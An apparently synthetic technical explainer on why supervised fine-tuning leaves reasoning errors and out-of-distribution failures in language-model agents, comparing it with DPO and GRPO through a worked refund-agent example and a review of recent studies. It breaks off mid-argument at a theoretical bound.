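# Limits of supervised fine-tuning for reasoning errors and out-of-distribution tasks in language model agents

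## How agents are trained on demonstrations, preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning adapts a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers collect examples of good output, called demonstrations, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce them. The method is stable and takes relatively little compute, and most procedures for turning a raw language model into a product start with it. Developers also use it to build agents, which are language models that work on a task over several steps, choosing actions such as tool calls and reading the results.

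Agents trained on demonstrations can copy many good transcripts and still reason wrongly. They can also fail when the task, tools or domain differs from the training data (out-of-distribution cases). Both weaknesses are well known, and some researchers conclude that developers should train agents on comparisons between better and worse outputs. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how each training method works.

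### A refund agent

Suppose a shop's support agent can give refunds within 30 days of delivery. On 4 April, a customer asks to return a lamp. The agent looks up the order and gets a record showing that the lamp was ordered on 1 March and delivered on 9 March. It then calls a tool that counts the days between two dates, reads the result, and either issues or refuses the refund. The correct count is 26 days, so the customer should get the money. But this agent tends to count from the order date by mistake, which gives 34 days and leads it to refuse.

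Most requests do not expose the fault, because the two counts give different results only when a request comes more than 30 days after the order but within 30 days of delivery. Under either count, a customer who writes a week after delivery usually gets a refund, and one who writes after three months gets a refusal.

The agent's *state* is everything it has in front of it when it chooses its next action. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, include in it the system instruction, the conversation so far, the available tools and the earlier observations, meaning whatever text came back from tools or from the customer. The *policy* is the set of probabilities that the model gives to each possible next action in a given state. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write it as

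$$e = (u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{n-1}, a_n),$$

where $u$ is the task instruction, each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is an observation. They treat the reasoning that the model writes before a tool call (its chain of thought) as part of the action. The probability that the agent produces its side of the trajectory is then the product of its choices along the way:

$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1}).$$

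$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The lamp case has three actions: look up, count and decide. Suppose that at the counting step, the policy gives probability 0.3 to the delivery date, 0.6 to the order date and 0.1 to everything else. A wrong choice also changes the next state, which now contains "34 days", and a refusal is sensible given that number.

### Demonstrations

For agents, *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the supervised fine-tuning loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

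$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ pairs tasks $q$ with successful trajectories $\tau$. The loss is the negative log-probability that the policy gives each demonstrated action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, summed over the trajectory and averaged over the dataset. If the policy gives the correct count a probability of 0.3, that action contributes about 1.20 to the loss, compared with about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

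Only the agent's own tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) enter the sum. Song and colleagues mask the tokens in the task description and observations. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such masking is used because the model should not learn to predict the output of the system that processes its tool calls. So the shop's order record influences the agent's next action but adds no term to the loss.

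The states in the formula always come from the demonstrator. When the model trains on the demonstrator's decision to refund, the text before that decision contains the demonstrator's lookup and count of 26 days. Within a single action, too, each target token follows the demonstrator's earlier tokens. In use, the model has to continue from text it wrote itself. This mismatch is known as exposure bias, and it can let small errors compound over a long task. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the method's intrinsic limits.

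The demonstrations usually come from a stronger model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes the dominant pattern in the literature on agents as one in which a capable teacher model performs the task and a student model learns to reproduce the full text of what the teacher wrote. According to Lambert, most datasets of tool use are synthetic because human-written records are expensive.

A model can also supply its own demonstrations. In *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, a developer samples many attempts at each task from the current model, scores them, and runs supervised fine-tuning on the good ones. Lambert reports that successful implementations have sampled 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. The scores can come from a reward model (a model trained to grade outputs) or, if the task has a checkable result, from checking that result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)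 describes a well-known version, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), in which the model generates reasoning and is fine-tuned only on reasoning that led to a correct answer, and the improved model then repeats the process. On the lamp request, roughly three attempts in ten would count from delivery and be kept, and the next version of the agent would count from delivery more often. On an easy request, though, checking only the final decision would also keep attempts that counted from the wrong date.

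Filtering discards every failed attempt. Ding (2026) points out in *AgentHER* that this is wasteful on hard tasks, since GPT-4o succeeded on only 14–20% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of work on websites. Ding instead relabels failures with instructions that match what the agent did. For example, an agent that opened the wrong customer's order has still correctly demonstrated how to open that order, so a developer can train a model to imitate the attempt under the new instruction.

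### Preference pairs

A *preference pair* holds two outputs for the same task or state, one marked better and one worse. For the refund agent, the state might be the moment just after the lookup. The better action counts from 9 March and the worse one from 1 March. Preference training raises the better output relative to the worse. Its most popular form is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The loss that Lambert gives for it can be written compactly as

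$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_c)-m(y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad m(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The prompt or state is $x$, the chosen output is $y_c$ and the rejected output is $y_r$. The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before preference training, normally after some supervised fine-tuning. The shift $m(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an output is under the policy than under the reference model. For each pair, the loss subtracts the rejected output's shift from the chosen output's and multiplies the difference by $\beta$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ then turns the scaled difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is averaged over the dataset of pairs, and it falls as the chosen outputs' shifts increase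 relative to those of the rejected outputs.

The role of $\beta$ is easier to understand from the problem that DPO solves. The goal is a policy that earns high reward without moving far from the reference model, with $\beta$ as the price of moving: a larger value keeps the model closer to where it started. The best policy for that goal multiplies the reference probability of each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy:

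$$r = \beta\,\big[\,m^{*}(y)+\log Z(x)\,\big].$$

Here $m^{*}$ is the shift $m$ for the best policy. The last term, $\log Z(x)$, comes from the rescaling and is hard to compute. But DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The term is the same for both outputs, so it cancels, leaving the loss above and no separate reward model to train. Song and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the environment, while Chen and Yuille use 0.008 and scale it down further for long actions.

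The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the right output becomes less likely. Take $\beta=0.1$ and the refund agent's starting probabilities of 0.3 for the right count and 0.6 for the wrong one. The loss starts at 0.693. If training moves the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, it drops to 0.635. If training moves them to 0.2 and 0.1, it drops further, to 0.626, even though the agent now gives the right count less often and puts most of its probability on other outputs. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out this possibility in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, and Lambert describes it as common in practice. Chen and Yuille guard against it by keeping a supervised term on the expert's action alongside the DPO loss.

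For agents, a preference pair can cover a whole trajectory or a single action. Song and colleagues compare whole trajectories, usually an expert's success against the agent's failure at the same task. Chen and Yuille compare single actions taken in the same state. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* also uses single steps, chosen at points in failed trajectories where a different action would have led to success.

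### Checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, each weighted by a score. Where a program can check the result, for instance by comparing the shop's final refund record with the correct one, no human or model has to judge the attempt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind, samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives each one an advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight refund the lamp correctly and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the successes have an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. Training then makes every token of a successful attempt more likely and every token of a failed one less likely, while limiting how far one update can go and penalising drift from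 the reference model. When all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the task's rewards don't change the model in that round.

### On-policy data and bad outputs

Comparisons between these methods often conflate where the training outputs came from with whether training uses the bad ones. Data are *on-policy* if the model being trained produced them and *off-policy* if they came from elsewhere, such as a stronger model or a much earlier version of the same one. Whether the method makes any output less likely is a separate question.

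| Source of the outputs | Imitates good outputs only | Also pushes bad outputs down |
|---|---|---|
| Another model or a person | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | DPO on a fixed set of other models' outputs |
| The model in training | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | GRPO; DPO on freshly sampled pairs |

DPO appears in two cells because its loss can be computed on pairs from any source. Lambert classes DPO as off-policy by default and methods such as GRPO as on-policy in derivation, though most developers run such methods slightly off-policy. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, took some of the outputs in their DPO pairs from the model they were tuning. Those of Olmo 3, a year later, took the chosen outputs from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, so the pairs did not include the trained model's own mistakes.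 Chen and Yuille's hybrid method takes the state and the good action from an expert, and uses as the bad action one that the student itself would probably have taken in that state.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that sampling from the current model covers more of the space of possible responses, while lowering the probability of bad outputs extracts a stronger signal from the available samples, so both seem to help.

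Le Roux and colleagues explain why training on bad outputs is risky when the data is off-policy. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so a crude method can keep lowering the probability of the same stored failure until it damages the model. Fresh samples limit this danger because the model seldom produces an output again once it has become rare. In their tests on grade-school mathematics problems, simple reinforcement learning got much worse as the data became more out of date. DPO held up better but fell well short of the method they propose. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the danger by dropping failures altogether, but it keeps the model close to the policy that generated the data.

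### The argument for preference training

With these pieces in place, the case against relying on supervised fine-tuning runs as follows.

1. Demonstrations inform the model only about good actions in the demonstrator's states.
2. Reasoning errors arise from the model's own tendencies, in states that it reaches itself.
3. Training the model against its own mistakes corrects them, and the correction carries over to new tasks.
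4. So developers should choose preference training.

Song and colleagues argued early on that training agents to imitate experts leaves the environment underexplored and so limits generalisation. Chen and Yuille argue that supervised fine-tuning shows the student the expert's action but never contrasts it with the error the student would probably have made in the same situation.

Demonstrations contain only right actions, but training on them also makes wrong actions less likely, because probabilities sum to one. In the refund example, a supervised update acting directly on the scores behind the probabilities would raise the score of the delivery date in proportion to 0.7 and lower that of the order date in proportion to 0.6, with only 0.1 of the decrease spread over everything else. The most likely mistake is therefore lowered the most, even though nobody labelled it as a mistake. Chen and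 Yuille prove that at the start of preference training, if bad actions are sampled from the reference model, the average DPO update points in the same direction as the supervised one. Anything DPO adds must therefore come later in training, or from the choice of states and bad actions.

The argument's second premise matters here because Chen and Yuille sample the student's mistakes only in the expert's states and never carry them out. A refund agent trained this way would learn not to count from the order date, but during training it would never face the state in which "34 days" is already on the screen. Their method still raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 21.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 41.4% on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. GRPO reached 40.0%. This result is direct evidence on preference training, and such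 evidence is rarer than one might expect. But it does not isolate the effect of the bad actions, because the method also rewrites each trajectory in several tool-call formats. A higher score on one benchmark also falls well short of showing that corrections carry over to new tasks.

Much of the evidence that people cite for carry-over comes from reinforcement learning, including the long dispute over whether supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. These results alone do not establish the third premise for DPO. A GRPO run differs from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations in both respects listed in the table, because the model works in states that its own actions produced and trains against its failures. If it then does better on unfamiliar tasks, either difference could be the cause. Rejection sampling fine-tuning has only the first difference, since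 it trains on the model's own outputs but discards the bad ones. DPO on a fixed dataset of other models' answers has only the second.

Some evidence also suggests that bad outputs affect training differently in DPO and GRPO. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split each method's updates into a part that makes good outputs more likely and a part that makes bad ones less likely. They then measured, at several points during training, whether each part moved the model towards the answers it gave to held-out prompts once fully trained. Under DPO on general chat data, the part that lowers bad outputs had no clear effect for prompts like those in training. For prompts from a different dataset, it moved the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. Under GRPO, it mostly offset the part that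 raises good outputs, which the researchers interpret as keeping the model exploring.

The DPO finding mildly supports the third premise, since the effect appeared on the unfamiliar prompts. But these were single chat responses to similar requests for help, which are very different from the multi-step work of an agent with new tools, and Wang and colleagues caution that the contrast does not in itself indicate better or worse performance. The conclusion in the fourth step needs further support. Even if training against mistakes works as the argument supposes, GRPO also does this, as does on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token that the student writes. According to Lambert, the developers of several leading open models of 2026 combine supervised fine-tuning, extensive reinforcement learning and this kind of distillation.

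## Kinds of reasoning error, and why good outputs can leave them in place

Reasoning errors have different causes, and training on good outputs affects them differently. The argument for preference training does not distinguish between them. The refund agent could go wrong in at least four ways.

The agent could make a slip. It normally counts from the delivery date, but in one attempt out of twenty it copies the order date into the tool call. It could follow a wrong rule and count from the order date nearly every time. It could lack a fact or a skill. For example, the shop's record might give the delivery date only as a carrier's code, and an agent that can't read the code has to guess. It could also reason badly and still reach the right result. If the customer writes on 16 March, an agent that counts from the order date gets 15 days instead of 7, but still correctly gives the refund.

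### Telling the errors apart

Neither a single failed attempt nor a benchmark score shows which of these faults the agent has. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that a model with 75% accuracy might fail the remaining tasks at random or for the same reason every time.

Repeated sampling helps distinguish these errors. Suppose a developer runs the lamp request of 4 April twenty times. If the agent only makes occasional slips, it will count 26 days in about nineteen attempts. If it follows a wrong rule, it will count 34 in nearly all of them. If it can't read the delivery date, its counts will vary and few or none will be right.

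The developer therefore needs to know both how often the agent succeeds and how far its wrong answers agree. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, use the success rate alone. They sample $K$ attempts at each problem and compute

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ is correct and 0 if not. Their version of supervised fine-tuning then gives the expert's solution more weight on problems where $\zeta$ is low. On six mathematics benchmarks, this adjustment raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 25.5 to 27.7. But a low $\zeta$ can mean either a wrong rule or a missing skill, and only the wrong answers themselves show which is more likely.

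The refund agent produces the right count with probability 0.3 and the wrong one with probability 0.6, so it mostly follows a wrong rule. A majority vote over many attempts would correct an occasional slip, but here it would still produce the refusal. But the chance of at least one right count in eight attempts is $1-0.7^8$, or about 94%, so the developer could easily find successes to train on. If the right count had a probability of only 0.02, that chance would be about 15%. Small samples can also mislead, because an agent that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

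Sampling alone can't always distinguish a wrong rule from a missing fact, because an agent that has never learned when the refund period starts may also count from the order date every time. The developer can check by giving the agent the rule and the two dates in a short prompt, without the rest of the conversation. *Aegis* (2025) describes tests of this kind. In its retail tasks, 88% of GPT-4.1's failures occurred after the agent had gathered the information it needed. The model could apply the shop's rules correctly in isolation but did worse when the prompt contained other material. A developer who demonstrated such a rule only in short, clean prompts would be teaching the agent a skill it already had.

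### Where agents go wrong

Several recent studies have tried to find the step where a failed attempt went wrong, which is often far from the visible failure. *AgentDebug* describes failures in which one root error spreads through later decisions, and sorts errors by whether they arise in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. When its debugging tool located the root error and gave the agent feedback on it, success across three benchmarks rose by 26% in relative terms. The agents received this feedback as they worked, so the result doesn't show what further training would have done.

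Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, annotated 170 failed trajectories by hand to find the first failure in each from which the agent did not recover. Their retail cases are the closest to the refund example. GPT-4o attempted 115 tasks from τ-bench and failed 39. In 13 of those failures, the agent lacked information it needed at that point. In 8 it misread the output of a tool, in another 8 it departed from its instructions or plan, and in 6 it misunderstood what the customer wanted. The other four had various causes, such as a request for which no tool existed. Annotators agreed closely on these labels. However, GPT-4o attempted each task only once, so the labels can't show which failures were slips and which would have happened every time.

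Wrong assumptions are also common among coding agents. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed attempts by command-line agents and traced 30.7% of the decisive errors to a false premise, the most common trigger. In these cases the agent assumed something about the task or its environment without checking it, then reasoned consistently with that assumption. The refund agent does the same when it refuses a refund because "34 days" is on the screen. The paper distinguishes such errors from failures of competence, in which the agent lacks the knowledge to do the task.

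These studies start from failures, so they cannot reveal bad reasoning behind a good result. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, also looked at successes. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 research tasks, each with two agent frameworks, which gave 2,790 trajectories. They divided every trajectory into spans, such as a search or a comparison of candidates. Two language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them against the full record. A span counted as an error if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent recovered from did not count by themselves.

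At least one error appeared in 97.3% of the failed trajectories and 36.9% of the successful ones. Together with the overall total, these shares imply that about 500 of roughly 1,370 successful trajectories contained an error. Experts marked 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of the spans in which an agent chose between candidates.

Not all of these successes involved false reasoning, since an unsupported claim can happen to be true, but all of them would have passed a check of the final answer. To expose this kind of fault, a developer has to inspect the steps or change the task until the fault affects the result. For the refund agent, the developer could keep the 16 March conversation and change the order date in the record to 1 February. The correct count from delivery is still 7 days, but the agent counts 43 days from the order date and refuses the refund.

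### What a demonstration does to a wrong action

A short calculation shows how much one demonstration lowers a wrong action in the same state. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each option and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the demonstration contains option $y$, a training step of size $\eta$ applied directly to the logits changes each one by

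$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(t_i - p_i),$$

where the target $t_i$ is 1 for option $y$ and 0 for every other option. The change is the target minus the current probability.

For the refund agent, a step of size 1 gives the earlier changes of +0.7 for the delivery date, −0.6 for the order date and −0.1 for everything else. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its change gives 0.604, 0.329 and 0.090. Dividing these by their total, 1.024, gives new probabilities of about 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09. A single demonstration nearly halves the probability of the wrong action and makes the right one the most likely.

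But this calculation treats a whole action as one option and changes the logits in only one state. In a real model, an action consists of many tokens, and each training step changes parameters that affect every other output.

### When right and wrong answers share their text

Wrong actions often start with the same words as right ones. Suppose the correct tool call and the mistaken one each have four tokens. The first three are identical, and the fourth is the date. Before training, the model gives each shared token a probability of 0.5, then gives the right date 0.4 and the wrong date 0.6. After some training on the correct call, it gives each shared token 0.9, then gives the right date 0.6 and the wrong date 0.4.

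| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | $0.5^3 \times 0.4 = 0.050$ | $0.9^3 \times 0.6 = 0.437$ |
| Mistaken call | $0.5^3 \times 0.6 = 0.075$ | $0.9^3 \times 0.4 = 0.292$ |

The correct call is now more likely than the mistaken one, but the mistaken call is almost four times as likely as it was before training. Its probability would fall below its starting value only if training reduced the probability of the wrong date to about 0.10.

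Whether this makes the agent worse depends on what it used to do instead. At the start, it opened with the three shared tokens only one time in eight. If its other outputs were malformed tool calls, its overall failure rate has dropped from 95% to 56%. If it usually asked the customer for the delivery date, which is slow but harmless, it now wrongly refuses far more refunds than before.

The training loss falls from 3.00 to 0.83 in this example, but about four-fifths of the drop comes from the shared tokens. The loss would therefore fall quickly even if the model's choice of date hardly changed. Preference training on the two calls would act only on the date, because the shared tokens cancel out of the comparison.

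Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, measured a similar effect on real text. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chat responses, and tracked the probability of the rejected answers during training. Both kinds of answer became more likely, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

Hong and colleagues attribute this to the loss having no term that penalises the rejected answer. The loss does lack such a term, but its gradient still pushes down every token other than the target at each position. A better explanation is that both answers are fluent replies to the same message and share much of their wording and style, so learning to write one kind also makes the other more likely. The experiment is also weak evidence about reasoning errors, because a rejected chat response may be less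 helpful than the chosen one without being wrong.

### How training on one answer affects others

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a more general account of how these effects spread. For one small training step, they approximate the change in the model's log-probabilities for one text after it trains on another as

$$\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(\chi_o)\,\mathcal{K}(\chi_o,\chi_u)\,\mathcal{G}(\chi_u).$$

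Here $\chi_u$ is the prompt and answer used in training, and $\chi_o$ is another prompt and answer that the researchers observe. $\mathcal{G}$ is the current probability minus the target, which is the same quantity as before with its sign reversed. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the model treats the two texts, meaning how much a parameter change that affects its predictions on one also affects its predictions on the other. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

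Training on an answer therefore makes similar answers more likely, but it also pushes the probability of other answers down, because probabilities must sum to one. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reports that during supervised fine-tuning, rephrased versions of the trained answer became more likely at first and less likely later. As the model grew confident in the trained answer, $\mathcal{G}$ shrank and the upward effect on similar answers weakened. Scrambled sentences, which have little in common with the trained answer, became less likely throughout.

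According to the thesis, supervised fine-tuning alone may not be enough to align a model because early training makes a wide range of similar responses more likely, including some that differ from the target in ways that matter. The mistaken tool call is one such response. Longer training may eventually make it less likely, but a developer who stops early could leave it more likely than it was at the start.

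By contrast, when Ren and Sutherland paired a prompt with the correct answer to a different training prompt, the probability of that mismatched answer rose throughout training. The model was learning to give the answer to its own prompt, and some of that learning carried over to the other one. They suggest that this may explain why fine-tuning can strengthen certain hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material that belongs to another.

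The refund agent could have a similar problem if the shop also offered a warranty that runs from the order date. Demonstrations of warranty requests would correctly count from that date, but because they look much like refund requests, they could reinforce the wrong rule for refunds. Filtering out bad outputs would not help, because every demonstration would be correct. Refund demonstrations would counteract the wrong rule, so the result would depend on the proportion of each kind of demonstration and on how clearly the prompts distinguished refund requests from warranty requests.

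### What a success filter keeps

So far the demonstrations have been correct. In practice, developers often select them by checking whether the attempt succeeded, which introduces two further biases. A hypothetical set of 100 refund requests shows both. In 90 of them, counting from the order date or the delivery date leads to the same decision, and in the other 10 only the delivery date gives the right one. The agent attempts each request once, counting from the delivery date 30% of the time and from the order date 60% of the time. The remaining 10% of attempts always fail.

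| Requests | Attempts | Successes kept | Counted from delivery | Counted from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates give the same decision | 90 | 81 | 27 | 54 |
| Only the delivery date gives the right decision | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 30 | 54 |

The filter removed every wrong decision, but 64% of the attempts it kept still used the wrong date. An agent that learned to copy these attempts exactly would count from the delivery date about 36% of the time, up from 30%. Two more rounds of sampling, filtering and training would raise that rate only to about 41%.

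The requests that could correct the agent have also become rarer, falling from 10% of the tasks to less than 4% of the kept attempts. Sampling more would fix this, because with eight attempts at each request and one success kept, about 94% of these harder requests would supply a demonstration. But two-thirds of the demonstrations from the easy requests would still use the wrong date.

A success filter also keeps trajectories in which the agent makes a damaging mistake and later repairs it. In *GeoDisaster*, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several agents analyse satellite data under explicit requirements for each step. They argue that a successful trajectory can contain violations of these requirements that later actions made up for, and that an agent trained to imitate it learns to tolerate violations, which causes problems when conditions change.

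One remedy is to keep the whole trajectory as context but leave the faulty steps out of the training loss. *SWE-Lego* (2026) does this for agents that fix software. It searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the responses that caused them, which improved performance by more than two points. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) reports that masking faulty turns in successful trajectories also helped two Qwen3 models that work with satellite images. These results suggest that imitating the bad steps in good trajectories measurably hurts performance. But a search for error messages misses mistakes like the refund agent's, because its call to the date tool is valid and returns a valid number.

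Other developers judge the process more directly. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), two critic models review successful and failed trajectories from agents that operate graphical interfaces, removing the incorrect steps and keeping the correct ones. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a filter that rates whole trajectories on how well the agent gathers evidence, responds to feedback and checks its work. An agent may succeed by using a leaked answer, or fail despite making a good diagnosis. These filters can catch a wrong date that an outcome check would miss, but only if the judge can identify the right one.

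### Exploring expert failures

The bias towards easy tasks is worst where successes are scarce. Hard problems may yield few good attempts to train on, as Le Roux and colleagues note, and finding them wastes a lot of computation. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether failed demonstrations could make up for the shortage.

Most of their experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's description. GPT-4 supplied the demonstrations but succeeded on only about 35% of the training tasks. Lan and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by rejection sampling fine-tuning, and it still failed about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed. In many of these, the agent bought an unsuitable product from the first page of results when it should have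 opened the next page or gone back to search again. GPT-4 had often tried those moves before failing for some other reason, but the success filter had discarded its failed attempts.

The method first trains the agent on the expert's successes. The agent then attempts every training task from the beginning and from five evenly spaced points along each expert trajectory, whether or not the expert succeeded. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the expert's actions up to that point probably helped, so they go into the training data along with the agent's own successful ending. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably did something harmful in between. In that case, training leaves out the harmful actions but includes any solution the agent has found from the resulting bad state. The process repeats over several rounds, using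 the ordinary supervised loss with no term that lowers the probability of bad outputs.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each trained agent completed, and the headings give the number of expert trajectories. ScienceWorld is a simulated environment for elementary science tasks.

| Training method | WebShop (11,338) | WebShop (2,835) | ScienceWorld (2,120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, all expert trajectories | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
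| Supervised fine-tuning, expert successes only | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 42.0 | 37.8 | 57.5 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning, six attempts per task | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| Exploring expert failures | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |

The last two methods ran the same number of simulations per task, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gap between them. On the larger WebShop dataset, making six attempts from the beginning of each task instead of one raised rejection sampling fine-tuning only from 52.0% to 53.6%. Imitating whole failed trajectories as well as successes scored nine points lower there than imitating the successes alone. The new method's gain came from picking out the useful parts of the failed trajectories. Adding failures and successes from the much cheaper GPT-3.5 raised its WebShop results further, to 62.0% and 50.0%, though with more simulations.

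The DPO row is direct, unfavourable evidence on preference training. It tests a method proposed by Song and colleagues that counts every action in a failed attempt as bad, including the useful ones. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the DPO agent explored each task only once per round, while the new method ran six simulations per task. Lan and colleagues suggest using the helpful actions they identify as the better side of preference pairs, which would be a fairer test of preference training.

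The method needs an environment that can restart from any intermediate state, which is easy in a simulated shop but hard with real customers. It also tries each expert state only once per round, so one mistake or lucky guess by the agent can mislabel the expert's actions. It still judges each attempt by the final result, so an agent could buy the right lamp for a bad reason and the attempt would enter the training data.

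## States the demonstrator never reached

Lan and colleagues gave their agent practice in states that an expert had reached by mistake. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such states. A demonstrator who counts correctly never sees "34 days" on the screen for a lamp that arrived 26 days ago, so no demonstration shows what to do next. The refund agent reaches that state in about six out of ten attempts and then has to rely on what it learned from other situations.

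Exposure bias is a case of *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that for agents, the shift can affect the whole history, including the agent's earlier reasoning and actions. The wrong count doesn't change the shop's records, but it stays in the conversation.

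### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total loss from this mismatch can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action at step $t$ in states the demonstrator reaches. If these probabilities average $\epsilon$, their sum is $T\epsilon$.

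Until its first departure, the learner follows the demonstrator's path and sees only the demonstrator's states. The chance that the first departure comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, good performance on the demonstrations guarantees nothing, so in the worst case the learner pays the full cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps from $t$ to the end. Adding up the possibilities gives

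$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator. One factor of $T$ counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps over which a mistake can do damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the cost really does grow this fast.

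Consider an agent with a 2% chance of error at each of 30 steps. About 55% of its runs are flawless, since $0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$. If it can never recover from its first error, the average number of steps it spends in failure is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{30}\left(1-0.98^t\right)\approx 7.7.$$

If the agent repairs every error at once, it averages only $30\times 0.02=0.6$ failed steps, compared with 7.7 if it never recovers. Doubling the task to 60 steps raises these averages to 1.2 and 25.6. The bound for the 30-step task is 18 failed steps, well above 7.7, because it is calculated as if every error happened at the start.

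A great deal therefore depends on whether the learner can recover from its mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's later work with Gordon gives a second bound. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$. When $u$ is 1, this gives the 0.6 steps above. But $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own states, including those that follow its mistakes, and demonstrations don't measure that rate. The refund agent can easily undo its mistake by counting again, but it still has to learn to do so when "34 days" is on the screen.

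### An objection from the theory

The argument so far holds the error rate fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how many demonstrations a learner needs, and their answer is much kinder to supervised fine-tuning. (Behaviour cloning is the name in robotics for learning from demonstrations in this way.) For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

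$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

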